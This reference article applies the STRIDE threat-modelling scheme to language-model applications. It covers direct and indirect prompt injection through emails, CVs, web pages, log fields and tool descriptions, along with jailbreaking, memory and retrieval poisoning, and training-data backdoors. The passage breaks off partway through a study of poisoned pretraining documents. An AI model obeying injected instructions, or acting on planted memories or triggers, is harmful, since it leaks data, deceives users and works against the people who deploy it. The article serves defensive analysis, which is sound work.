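# AI threats and the STRIDE model: instruction hijacking, context poisoning, model inversion and output manipulation

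## STRIDE and how AI applications differ from the software it was made for

STRIDE is a list of six kinds of threat to a computer system: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Software engineers use it in threat modelling, which means writing down what a team is building, what can go wrong and what to do about each problem, ideally before anyone has written much code. Microsoft introduced the list in 1999 and first applied it to products such as Windows NT and Office. Engineers now also apply it to applications built on large language models, which produce text by predicting it one fragment at a time.

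These applications still run on servers with passwords and databases, so they face the older threats. They also face threats that work through the model's behaviour. An attacker can put instructions in an email so that a model reading it obeys them (instruction hijacking), or plant false content in documents and notes that a model will read later (context poisoning). Someone with access to a model can try to reconstruct features of its training data from its outputs (model inversion). An attacker can also steer a model's output to harm the person or program that relies on it (output manipulation). Engineers disagree about whether STRIDE's six categories, which date from 1999, cover these threats, partly because they mean different things by "cover".

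### The 1999 memo and its six categories

In *The threats to our products* (1999), Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg asked every Microsoft product team to go through the six STRIDE categories during design. Their memo appeared in an internal journal. Adam Shostack, who later ran Microsoft's threat-modelling process, writes in *20 Years of STRIDE* that the public could not read the memo for more than a decade.

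The memo distinguishes between threats, vulnerabilities and attacks, which people often confuse. A threat is any potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", with an undesirable effect on the system. A vulnerability is the flaw that lets it happen, and an attack is what an intruder does to exploit the flaw. A threat therefore does not need an attacker. One of the memo's examples under repudiation is a user who deletes sensitive files, perhaps by accident, on a system that keeps no record of the deletion.

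Later work at Microsoft paired each category of threat with the security property it violates. Hernan, Lambert and colleagues set out the pairs in *Threat Modeling* (2006). The definitions below follow Shostack's *STRIDE chart* (2007), a teaching aid for developers.

| Category | Property violated | Meaning | Ordinary example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authenticity | Impersonating something or someone else | Logging in with another person's password |
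| Tampering | Integrity | Modifying data or code without authority | Changing a program file on disk or a message on the network |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Claiming not to have performed an action | "I didn't send that email", where no log shows otherwise |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Exposing information to someone with no right to see it | Publishing a customer list on a web site |
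| Denial of service | Availability | Denying or degrading service to users | Crashing a web site |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorization | Gaining capabilities without proper authorization | A limited user becomes an administrator |

Some definitions were broader in the 2007 chart than in the memo. The memo called the first category "spoofing of user identity", while the chart covered pretending to be a person, a web site or a Windows system file. The chart also extended tampering, which the memo had defined in terms of data, to include code.

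STRIDE sorts threats mainly by what goes wrong for the system, so its categories overlap and a single technique can fall into several. Kohnfelder and Garg's memo lists the buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data into a piece of memory than the piece can hold, under four of the six headings, because it can corrupt data, leak the contents of memory, crash a server or run an attacker's code with high privileges. Prompt injection, the technique of slipping instructions into text that a model will read, should also fit more than one category.

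### From a diagram to a list of questions

In the early years, Microsoft's teams mostly brainstormed to find threats. Shostack wrote in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (2008) that brainstorming may work for experts, but even they leave gaps and do not reliably repeat their results. Microsoft replaced it with STRIDE per element, which starts from a data flow diagram of the system. The diagram shows outside parties (people or systems beyond the team's control), processes (running code), data stores (data at rest, such as files and databases) and data flows (data moving between the other parts). Dotted lines mark trust boundaries, where the two sides operate with different privileges.

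For each kind of part, the analyst asks only about the threats that tend to occur there:

| Element | S | T | R | I | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside party | ✓ | | ✓ | | | |
| Process | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Data store | | ✓ | logs only | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Data flow | | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | |

Logs get the extra letter because an attacker who can wipe a log can deny whatever it recorded.

The chart is based more on experience than on theory, and derives from an unpublished analysis of known vulnerabilities by Shawn Hernan and Michael Howard. The vulnerabilities, which all predate language-model applications, came from the public CVE list and Microsoft's own security response centre. Shostack made "no claim of universal applicability" for the chart. It concentrated on issues for which Microsoft issued updates, and he thought other organisations might extend it or replace it with a list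 suited to their own products.

One example is a staff assistant, a language-model application that a company gives its employees. It reads incoming mail, searches company documents, keeps notes in a memory between sessions and can send mail. Its data-flow diagram has two outside parties, the employee and a correspondent who writes from elsewhere. It has two processes, the application, which is ordinary code, and the model. Microsoft's *Data-flow diagram elements* defines a process as a task that receives, modifies or redirects input to output, and the model fits that definition. The documents and the memory are the two stores. Six flows connect the parts: mail in, mail out, and one each between the application and the employee, the model, the documents and the memory.

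The chart gives four questions about the outside parties, twelve about the processes, six about the stores and eighteen about the flows. The total is forty, or forty-one if the company also relies on the memory as a log of what the assistant did. The questions include whether someone else could pose as the employee, whether an outsider could alter the documents and whether a flood of mail could stop the application from working. For each threat it finds credible, the team redesigns the system, applies a standard defence, devises a special one or accepts the risk, in that order of preference. It then checks that the diagram still matches the finished code.

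Hernan and colleagues call the boundaries perhaps the most subjective part of the diagram. For the staff assistant, one boundary clearly separates the company from the correspondent and crosses both mail flows. Another belongs between the employee and the application if the application can access documents the employee isn't allowed to open. If an outside vendor hosts the model, a third boundary goes around it.

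Analysts differ over how far to trust data flows inside a trust boundary. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), a case study that builds on a STRIDE-per-element analysis of a healthcare application, drew eight boundaries and assumed that flows within each one were secure. Hernan and colleagues would spend less effort on internal flows than on exposed ones but would still examine them, because the modeller may have misplaced the boundary and because systems change. Their approach suits the staff assistant better, because its memory sits well inside the company but may contain a sentence from an email a stranger sent the week before.

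### How the application builds a context and calls tools

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, the fragments into which software cuts text, and produces further tokens. The input for one response is the model's context. In the standard formula, the model assigns each possible next token $y_t$ a probability

$$P(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, C)$$

where $C$ is the context and $y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}$ are the tokens produced so far. People who wrote prompts by hand could think of $C$ as one fixed string. *A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) treats it instead as a set of components $c_1, \dots, c_n$ that a program puts together as needed, among them the system's instructions and information kept from earlier interactions.

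Ordinary code assembles the prompt. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) lists what such code may include besides the immediate request: general instructions, the state of the environment, the results of earlier actions, material from long-term memory and the actions open to the model. The context window limits the prompt's length, so the code must also choose what to include. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a coding assistant in which one component selects material for the context and another then trims it to a token budget. The designer of the trimming step decides whether a shortened passage keeps a record of its source.

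A tool is a function that the model can call through the application, such as a document search. A model that chooses and carries out actions this way over several steps is an agent. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes how a tool call works. The application includes descriptions of the available tools in the context. To call a tool, the model produces a structured request with the tool's name and arguments instead of plain text. The application runs the tool, adds the result to the context and calls the model again.

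Suppose the employee asks the staff assistant whether the printer supplier has replied about the March invoice, and whether the amount is right. The application combines the developer's instructions (the system prompt), the tool descriptions, some notes from memory and the employee's question. The model returns a request to read the supplier's latest email. The application fetches the email and appends its text. The model then returns a request to search the company documents for the purchase order, and the application appends the purchase order too. On the third call, the model might return an answer for the employee or a request to send the supplier a reply.

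By that third call, the context contains text from the developer, the employee, earlier sessions, the supplier and whoever wrote the purchase order. In the diagram, all of this text reaches the model through the single data flow between application and model, and none of the trust boundaries drawn earlier separates the supplier's text from the developer's.

An analyst can draw the application in finer detail. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), a source-code audit of agent software, splits tampering in two because attacker-controlled data crosses two structurally different boundaries, one at the component that builds the prompt and the other where the software loads and launches tools. In the staff assistant, the first is where the supplier's email enters the context, and the second is where the model's output becomes a sent message. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing,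 and addressing risk in AI systems* now describes prompt assembly as "a first-class security boundary", and Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* tells teams to map prompt construction, memory access and tool calls explicitly. A conventional diagram can show all of these if the analyst knows to include them.

### Assumptions that AI applications strain

An analyst working through the chart can usually assume that a program keeps data separate from instructions. The staff assistant's ordinary code treats an email as data, storing and displaying it whatever words it contains. The model has no such separation. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as saying that "there is only ever 'next token'". The formula above has one term for the entire context and none for who wrote which part. Developers can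 mark a passage as data or train a model to prioritize instructions from the right source, but NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* describes such measures as attempts to overlay the distinction between data and instructions on a technology that inherently lacks it.

Older software broke this assumption too. Kohnfelder and Garg list "running untrusted data as native code" under elevation of privilege. SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form becomes part of a database command, is the same kind of failure. Programmers can fully prevent SQL injection, but the NCSC thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection.

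A data flow diagram also gives each part a fixed role. The security firm Bishop Fox, in *Taking Maestro in Stride*, considers STRIDE particularly suited to systems whose components behave predictably and keep clearly defined roles. In the staff assistant, a document serves as reference material, but a sentence in it can change what the model does next. The model summarises mail and also determines whether mail is sent. The application runs only the tools its developers registered, with the permissions they granted, so the arrows in the diagram stay fixed. The model's output determines which arrow the application uses and what travels along it. Cloud Security Alliance's *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* therefore overstates the matter, for an application like this one, in describing an agent's trust boundaries as dynamic and defined by the model's behaviour as it runs.

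That is still enough to undermine an assumption that *TRACE* (Beyer, 2026) finds in almost all threat-modelling methods, namely that a system is behaving correctly if every permission check passes. Beyer is writing about organisations, with their administrators and signatories, but the point also applies to AI applications. The staff assistant has permission to read documents and send mail, so it could mail a confidential document to the correspondent without failing any check. Kohnfelder and Garg put the human equivalent, an administrator who misuses legitimate powers, outside the six STRIDE categories, among threats that software alone cannot completely address.

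Testing a defence normally relies on a program responding the same way to the same input. A generative model may respond differently each time, so Microsoft advises teams to consider a range of behaviour, including rare and severe outcomes. In a product used worldwide, a one-in-a-million response can occur thousands of times a day. Hernan and colleagues had worried about rare failures because an attacker can deliberately create the exact conditions that trigger a one-in-a-billion flaw. An attacker has less precise control over a model but can keep trying, so a defender learns little from seeing an attack fail once.

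Microsoft advises limiting the damage a failure can do, and contrasts this with traditional threat modelling, which it says assumes that teams can mitigate risks completely. Its own earlier staff did not assume this. Hernan and colleagues told readers that they could not prove a system secure, and Shostack's 2008 list of responses included accepting the risk. Residual risk is not new, but with a model, some of it lies in the component that interprets the input, where a conventional team would have expected to fix the bug.

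### Four tests of fit

When people say that STRIDE does or does not cover a threat, they may mean any of four things. The four tests below distinguish these meanings. They were devised for this reference, and no security standard prescribes them. A stolen password serves as a simple example.

A threat passes the test of *placement* if at least one category's definition covers it. Logging in with a stolen password passes, for example, because it means impersonating the password's owner, and the 1999 memo lists the successful use of false credentials under spoofing. The test is easy to pass because the definitions are broad.

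*Agreement* is harder, because analysts who work separately must choose the same category. The memo puts passwords that an eavesdropper can read off the network under spoofing, and a Windows file that can reveal a user's credentials under information disclosure. One analyst will be thinking of the login and another of the theft, and neither is wrong. Hernan and colleagues noted that when an attacker deletes an entry from a list of salespeople, it could be called denial of service, but they called it tampering and advised readers not to get hung up over terminology. That advice is sensible as long as somebody writes the threat down. Disagreement starts to matter when a company compares two analyses, counts its threats by category or picks a defence from the label.

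The test of *discovery* is whether going through the list leads an analyst to a threat that he or she would otherwise have missed. For the stolen password it does, since the chart puts spoofing against the employee and the question almost states the answer. Other threats slip past. In their worked example, a sales-reporting system for a fictional company, Hernan and colleagues go through the elements one by one without noticing that a salesperson could submit the same figures twice to win a trip to Hawaii. A more specific question from a published set of attack trees, about protection against replayed messages, brings it to light. (They reach replay by way of tampering, while the memo lists it under spoofing.)

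Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* still recommends STRIDE, especially for novices, but warns that it may miss design flaws that only "thinking like an attacker" will catch. Shostack found in 2008 that advice to think like an attacker meant nothing to many engineers, and compared it to asking security experts to think like a professional chef. If he was right, novices depend heavily on the questions STRIDE gives them.

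*Control* is the test of whether the category points to a defence that works. When a thief logs in with a stolen password, the threat is spoofing, which violates authenticity, so the analyst looks for stronger authentication. A second login factor stops a thief who has only the password. An analyst who filed the threat under information disclosure would encrypt the stored passwords, which also helps, but at an earlier step. If an administrator sells the payroll file to a competitor, the threat clearly fits information disclosure, and most analysts would file it there. But the usual defences of confidentiality are access checks and encryption, which don't stop an administrator who passes the checks and holds the key.

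## Instruction hijacking through prompt injection

Suppose the supplier's email about the March invoice contains an extra sentence telling the staff assistant to send the purchase order to an address outside the company. If the assistant sends the order, the supplier has hijacked the assistant through prompt injection, because the model has followed an instruction from a source with no authority to give one.

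### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types into the application. An employee might tell the staff assistant to disregard the developer's instructions and print them out. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker never touches the application but writes something that it will process later, as the supplier did. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs against a job's requirements. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. (David C is how the NCSC's technical director for platforms research signs his post.)

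Jailbreaking is a user's attack on the rules that a model's maker trained into it, such as a refusal to help build a weapon. Simon Willison, the software developer who named prompt injection, distinguishes it from jailbreaking by how the application builds its prompt. maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* quotes him as saying that "if there's no concatenation of trusted and untrusted strings, it's not prompt injection", where concatenation means joining pieces of text end to end. A user who persuades a model to write something forbidden, with no developer's prompt involved, has therefore jailbroken it rather than carried out a prompt injection.

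A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may well refuse to help with the weapon. The same training may not stop it from sending a purchase order, which is ordinary office work and does harm here only because the wrong person asked for it.

The term is used more loosely than Willison would like. According to the security vendor Pillar Security, two widely used catalogues, MITRE ATLAS and the LLM Top 10 from the software-security foundation OWASP, count jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a document describing the model's tests, defines prompt injection more narrowly, as a malicious instruction hidden in tool results, which excludes the direct form. Two published "injection rates" may therefore count different attacks.

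### How the attack got its name

On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside published experiments with GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. He asked it to translate a passage into French. The passage contained an instruction to ignore those directions and produce a different sentence, and the model followed it. It did so again after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain such tricks. The next day Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, argued that this was a security flaw and proposed the name "prompt injection". Willison later credited a Twitter user who had used the term four months earlier. According to Schulhoff (2024), in *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking*, the company Preamble probably discovered the attack first but did not initially publicise it.

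A recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work. Strangers soon got it to reveal its instructions and threaten to overthrow the president if he did not support remote work.

In these cases the attacker was the person typing. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave the first systematic account of the indirect form. They demonstrated attacks on Bing's GPT-4-based chat service, code-completion tools and their own test applications. For instance, when a user opened the chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser, instructions on the current web page could affect the model even if the user couldn't see them. An attacker could also put instructions where a search would find them, send them by email or trick users into pasting them in themselves.

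Greshake and colleagues sorted the resulting threats by harm because they expected techniques to change. Their categories are information gathering, fraud, intrusion, malware, manipulated content and loss of availability. STRIDE also sorts threats by what goes wrong, and several of these fit it easily. An injection that leaks the purchase order is information disclosure, and one that makes the assistant useless is denial of service. Analysts disagree about how to classify the step before the harm, in which the model follows instructions in text it should only have read.

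### One sequence with learned labels

A model receives its whole context as one sequence of tokens, so developers use markers to label each passage with a role, such as the developer's instructions, the user's message, the model's own reasoning or the output of a tool. They then train the model to give some roles more authority than others. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) states the rule that tool output is to be "incorporated, but never obeyed".

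Tool markers are tokens in the same sequence as everything else. The model still uses a hostile sentence between two markers when it computes the next token, and whether it gives that sentence less authority depends on what it learned in training.

Ye and colleagues tested how well models had learned to tell roles apart. They took passages of ordinary web text, wrapped each one in the markers for five different roles in turn, and recorded the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to guess each token's role from its activations. Because the words were the same for every role, the probe could learn only from the differences the markers made to the activations.

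The researchers then used the probe on text written in the style of a user. In one model, the probe gave this text a 99.7% probability of being the user's when the markers labelled it as user text, and still gave it 87.6% when the researchers relabelled it as tool output. The model was identifying the speaker largely by the text's style, which an attacker controls.

The same measure predicted how often attacks succeeded. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe measured the least confusion about roles to 70% where it measured the most. Ye and colleagues conclude that role confusion is the mechanism of prompt injection. Their evidence strongly suggests that confusion contributes, but a model could also recognise a passage as somebody's email and still follow the instructions in it. They acknowledge that earlier studies, which looked only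 at outputs, could not distinguish the two failures.

A model might resist prompt injection for two reasons. It may detect that the text came from a tool, in which case the wording of the attack should not matter. Or it may recognise the pattern from similar attacks in its training data, so an unfamiliar attack can get through. A high score on known attacks doesn't show which of these explains the resistance.

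### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison chose the name "prompt injection" because the flaw resembled SQL injection, which affects programs that paste a visitor's input into a database command. If such a program looks up users by name, a visitor can type a quotation mark to end the name early and then add their own command, such as one that deletes the table.

A parameterised query prevents this. The programmer writes

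`select * from users where username = ?`

and hands over the username separately. The question mark is a slot for a value, and nothing in that slot can become part of the command. If the visitor types a deletion command, the database looks for a user with that peculiar name and finds none.

In 2022 Willison hoped for something similar from language models, with one input for the instructions and another for the data. One version of GPT-3 already accepted two such inputs, but instructions placed in the data still hijacked it because only the interface kept the two texts apart. Four days after naming the attack, Willison wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. By April 2023 he thought the two-input solution would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the current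 architecture.

David C goes further and calls the comparison with SQL injection dangerous. He argues that a database engine executes instructions and stores or uses data, so a defence can enforce a distinction that a language model lacks. Security staff familiar with SQL injection may expect a proper fix for prompt injection, install a product that promises one and consider the problem solved. He warns against any product that claims to stop prompt injection. He also warns against filters for known phrases, because an attacker can reword a sentence in endless ways. He suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

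He also fears that AI applications will repeat the history of SQL injection, but without a fix like the parameterised query. SQL injection dates from the 1990s and peaked around 2010, when many websites already relied on databases. It took a decade of breaches to produce better defaults.

Willison and David C disagree less than their wording suggests. The comparison between prompt injection and SQL injection is accurate about the cause, since untrusted text ends up acting as a command in both cases, but it wrongly suggests that the same fix would work. David C therefore prefers to describe the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged component that an outsider can manipulate into acting on their behalf.

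### Spoofing, tampering or elevation of privilege

Engineers can argue for putting prompt injection under any of three STRIDE categories, but each argument depends on a premise that fails in some cases.

Shostack defines spoofing as impersonating something or someone else. Prompt injection arguably fits this definition because an injected instruction works because the model mistakes it for the user's or the developer's. Anthropic similarly describes a successful attack as one where the model follows the instruction as if it had come from the user, and Ye and colleagues' measurements lend support. On this view, the supplier's email impersonates the employee and deceives the model, even if it would deceive no human reader.

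But the supplier can write from his own address, sign his own name and address the assistant openly, without impersonating anyone. If the model correctly identifies the text as the supplier's and still follows the instructions in it, its error is about his authority to give them. Spoofing therefore describes only the injections that imitate a trusted source.

Prompt injection can be classed as tampering, which means modifying data or code without authority, if the model's instructions count as something an attacker can damage. Microsoft includes the integrity of instructions, prompts and contextual data among the assets that a team should protect. The employee's question and the developer's prompt determined what the assistant would do, and the supplier's sentence changed it without authority.

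Prompt injection need not change any data. The developer's prompt is intact, the email arrived as its author wrote it, and the application added it to the context as designed. Adrien Merveille of the security company Check Point describes a starker case in Clubic's *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA*. A company used AI agents to check its security logs for signs of attack. Intruders put an instruction in a free-text field of their own web requests, telling the agent to stop logging traffic from their address for ten minutes. The log recorded the requests accurately, and the agent followed the instruction when it read them.

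Tool descriptions raise the same difficulty. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports a survey by the vendor Ox Security, which examined, among other components, MCP servers, which supply tools to AI agents. Of those it flagged, 82% were already malicious in the first version it observed, so a defender looking for unauthorised changes would have had no clean version to compare them with.

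The tampering label fits better when an attacker edits a document that the company already holds, especially if the model will read the text again in later sessions, than when the attacker sends an email. A hostile email changes the assembled prompt rather than any file, but so does every honest email. The hostile one differs in that the model obeys it, and calling it tampering doesn't explain why the model does so.

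The argument for classifying this attack as elevation of privilege is that the supplier gains capabilities without proper authorization. He is allowed to email the company, but not to search its documents or send mail from its account. Once the assistant obeys him, he can do both through the assistant. Greshake and colleagues make a related point when they compare processing retrieved text to running arbitrary code, which the 1999 memo lists under elevation of privilege.

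One objection is that the email changes no permissions, since the assistant could already read documents and send mail before it arrived. Moshe Siman Tov Bustan, who leads research at Ox Security, says that "the agent already has the permissions it needs" and that attackers only have to convince it to use them.

This objection fails because the definition concerns whoever gains a capability, which here is the supplier. Elevation of privilege therefore fits the staff assistant case well. It fits the case of Goodside's translator much less well, because that model had no tools and he gained control over only one French sentence.

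Most prompt injections fit the STRIDE definition of spoofing, tampering or elevation of privilege, and some fit all three. Analysts may therefore classify the same attack differently. One who focuses on the apparent source of the injected text will choose spoofing, one who focuses on the altered prompt will choose tampering, and one who focuses on the powers gained by whoever supplied the text will choose elevation of privilege. The published definitions can support each choice.

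### What each label suggests as a defence

The choice of label matters more when a team uses it to pick a defence. The standard defence against spoofing is authentication, so the company could require every supplier to sign its mail cryptographically. A valid signature would show that the message was signed with the supplier's key, but the model might still obey the instruction inside it. A dishonest supplier has a valid key, and so does an attacker who has taken over the supplier's account.

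Authentication has the same limit. OWASP's *Input threats*, a catalogue of attacks and controls, recommends that operators authenticate a model's users, but adds that indirect prompt injection can occur within sessions the operator allows. The employee who asks about the invoice is who she claims to be, so verifying her identity does not prevent the attack. OWASP also recommends limiting how often each person can query a model, but notes that this does not stop an attack that works on the first try.

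Defences against tampering include checksums, signatures and restrictions on who may edit a file. These can help confirm that a document is the one its author approved, which is useful against an intruder who rewrites the company's purchasing policy. The supplier's email, however, would pass these checks because nobody has altered it.

Authentication still helps somewhat. An application that passes on mail only from known correspondents shuts out most attackers, but the model is just as likely as before to follow injected instructions from those who remain.

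Treating the attack as elevation of privilege is more useful because it leads to limits on what the assistant may do. David C quotes a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from a party, its privileges drop to those of that party. The model may still obey the supplier, but it can then do no more than the supplier could have done without it. Ordinary code enforces this limit, so the wording of the email cannot change it.

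If a team applies the rule strictly, the assistant can't compare the supplier's email with the purchase order, as the employee asked. The supplier has no right to search company documents, so the assistant would lose the access it needs once the email enters the context. Most companies would probably relax the rule, letting the assistant read the purchase order but asking the employee to approve any message it sends outside. Microsoft recommends both least-privilege access to tools and human approval for risky or irreversible actions. With the approval step, a hijacked assistant could no longer email the purchase order to an outsider by itself, though it could still give the employee a false answer about the invoice.

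### A web page that asks politely

Some injections do not look like attacks. For example, a hotel might describe its rooms on its web page and then add a polite request that any AI system summarising the page mention the new swimming pool. A traveller then has a model summarise the page, and the summary mentions the pool.

It isn't obvious that the model broke the rule that tool output should be incorporated but never obeyed, because the pool is on the page and a good summary might have included it anyway. A tester could check by deleting the hotel's request, leaving the pool in the description, and running the summary many times. The model had been following the hotel's instruction if the pool now appears much less often, and was reporting a fact if it appears just as often.

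Some researchers would count that as a failure even if the request is harmless. Willison's *51 items tagged "promptinjection"* describes a 2024 test that hid a question about the river running through London in a passage the model was supposed to treat as data. The model failed if "Thames" appeared in its output. Anthropic's definition requires a malicious instruction, so it would probably exclude the hotel example. The example would count as a minor hijacking under a broader definition, which covers any case where a model follows an instruction from someone with no authority to give it.

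STRIDE is a poor fit for a case in which a hotel's web page asks a model to mention the swimming pool in a traveller's summary. The hotel is not spoofing the traveller, and it is not tampering, because it may write what it likes on its own page. The request elevates the hotel's privileges only if choosing what goes into a summary requires authorization, which is a stretch for one sentence about a pool. The hotel could also ask the model to leave out bad reviews, much as Greshake and colleagues warned that injected prompts could make search chatbots hide sources or insert undisclosed advertising. The model would fail in the same way, and only the harm to the traveller would differ. Restricting the model's tools would not prevent either failure, because the model needs only permission to write a summary to carry out the hotel's request.

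### How often current models obey

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants attempted 272,000 indirect prompt injections against 13 leading models. The 41 scenarios covered tool use, coding and computer use. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with attack success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several model families, so not all of the weaknesses were specific to one model's training.

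Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 gives results from four tests. The figures below are for the model with extended thinking, a setting in which it reasons at length before answering.

| Test | Design | No added safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | 1,130 attacks selected from a contest with 28 scenarios | 0.2% chance of success in 1 attempt, 2.0% within 15 | Not reported |
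| Coding | Adaptive attack tool, 200 attempts on each of 40 scenarios | 0.56% of attempts, 13 scenarios | 0.18% of attempts, 4 scenarios |
| Computer use | Adaptive attack tool, 200 attempts on each of 14 scenarios | 0.54% of attempts, 1 scenario | 0.25% of attempts, 1 scenario |
| Browser use | Professional testers' attacks, 10 attempts on each of 129 scenarios | 3.70% of attempts, 11 scenarios | No successes |

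The security firm Gray Swan built the benchmark in the top row with the British and American governments' AI institutes and several developers. Anthropic also ran it on other companies' models. Within 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded against Meta's Muse Spark 16.5% of the time and against the three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 between 20.0% and 43.9% of the time. Anthropic competes with these companies, but the comparison if anything favours their models, because Anthropic tested its own without extra safeguards while the others ran as public services that may have had some.

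An average success rate can understate the risk for some tasks. If every attempt in the coding test had independently had a 0.56% chance of success, 200 attempts per scenario would have broken about two-thirds of the scenarios. They broke one-third, so the successes must have clustered in certain tasks. A company whose application resembles one of those tasks faces a much higher rate than 0.56%.

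The setting can affect whether prompt injection succeeds as much as the model does. VentureBeat reports that the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and the figure rose to 78.6% with 200 attempts.

Anthropic calls its adaptive tests deliberately permissive, because a real attacker usually doesn't know the target system and risks detection with each try. That is fair for an attack on one company, but an attacker who plants text on a popular web page gets an attempt at every agent that reads it. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports a recent experiment in which attackers who kept revising their text got through more often, even against defences that stopped nearly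 every known attack.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* based its headline on the zero in the bottom row. The model achieved that result with Anthropic's strongest safeguards, which scan incoming tool results for instructions and separately block dangerous outgoing actions. The model alone failed in 11 scenarios. Even with the safeguards, zero failures in 129 scenarios is statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2%, assuming the scenarios are a fair sample of what attackers will try.

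## Context poisoning and training-data poisoning

The injected sentence in the supplier's email from the previous section lasted only until the employee closed the conversation and the application discarded the context. An attacker who wants a longer effect has to plant content where a model will learn from it or read it again, which is called poisoning. In training-data poisoning, the model learns from the planted text, which changes its weights (the numbers that determine its output). Context poisoning leaves the weights unchanged and plants content in documents, memory or tools that the model will read later.

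### Four places to plant content

An attacker can plant content in training data, a retrieval store (the documents an application searches for passages to add to the context), an agent's long-term memory, or a tool's results or description. The table lists tool results and descriptions separately because they last different lengths of time.

| Place | Who can write there | How long the effect lasts | People affected | What deletion achieves |
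|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Anyone whose web pages the developer collects, and contractors who write examples | As long as the model stays in use, though further training can weaken it | Every user of the model | Nothing for a model that has already learned from it |
| Retrieval store | Anyone who can edit or upload a document, or alter a source the store copies | Until someone removes the document | Everyone whose question brings it up | Protects later answers |
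| Long-term memory | The agent, and through it anyone whose text the agent reads | Until someone removes the entry | One user, or many if agents share the memory | Works only if entries derived from it go too |
| Tool result | Whoever controls the content the tool fetches | One session, unless the agent saves it | The user in that session | Little, since the context disappears anyway |
| Tool description | The tool's publisher | As long as the tool stays installed | Everyone who installed it | Removing the tool protects later sessions |

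Tool descriptions are part of the context, so a hostile one can reach the model even in sessions where nobody uses the tool. Most of the servers that Ox Security flagged in its survey were malicious from the start, which suggests that the attacker is usually the publisher.

Content can also outlast the session it arrived in. The staff assistant receives an email as a tool result, which should last only one session, but it may save a note about the email. OWASP's *Runtime conventional security threats* treats hostile text in the current context as typically a prompt-injection problem, unless the session writes it elsewhere.

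### A false statement and a delayed instruction

An attack is classed as poisoning based on where the attacker puts the content, and as prompt injection based on whether the model obeys it. An attack can be either or both.

Context can be poisoned without prompt injection. Suppose the company lets suppliers upload paperwork to a shared folder, and the printer supplier uploads a summary of its contract that wrongly mentions a 5% price rise every March. When the employee asks whether the March invoice is correct, the assistant finds the summary and says the invoice is correct. A filter that looks for instructions would not catch the summary because it contains none. The model treated the document as information, as its developers intended.

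*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes an email that falsely claims the user prefers to have outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An assistant without memory that acts on this claim leaks one invoice. An assistant with memory may save the claim as a preference and forward every later invoice too, long after the email is no longer in its context.

Some attacks mix false statements with instructions in a way that makes the distinction hardly matter. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a scenario from the security firm Forcepoint, in which hidden text on a web page says that ABC Travel Support is the official emergency booking provider and should always be recommended. The assistant saves this as a fact. A month later, an airline cancels the user's flight, and the assistant recommends ABC Travel Support.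 Either the false claim that the company is the official provider or the instruction to recommend it might have produced the same result.

### 250 documents in the training data

Earlier research on poisoning a model's initial training data assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of it. That would make large models safer, because they train on so much text that an attacker could not plausibly supply even 0.1% of it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on that percentage.

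The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, mostly on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data. Each poisoned document contained a snippet of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The aim was to implant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the trigger does, which in this case was producing gibberish. The researchers also varied the amount of clean data for the two smaller sizes and trained each set-up three times, for a total of 72 models.

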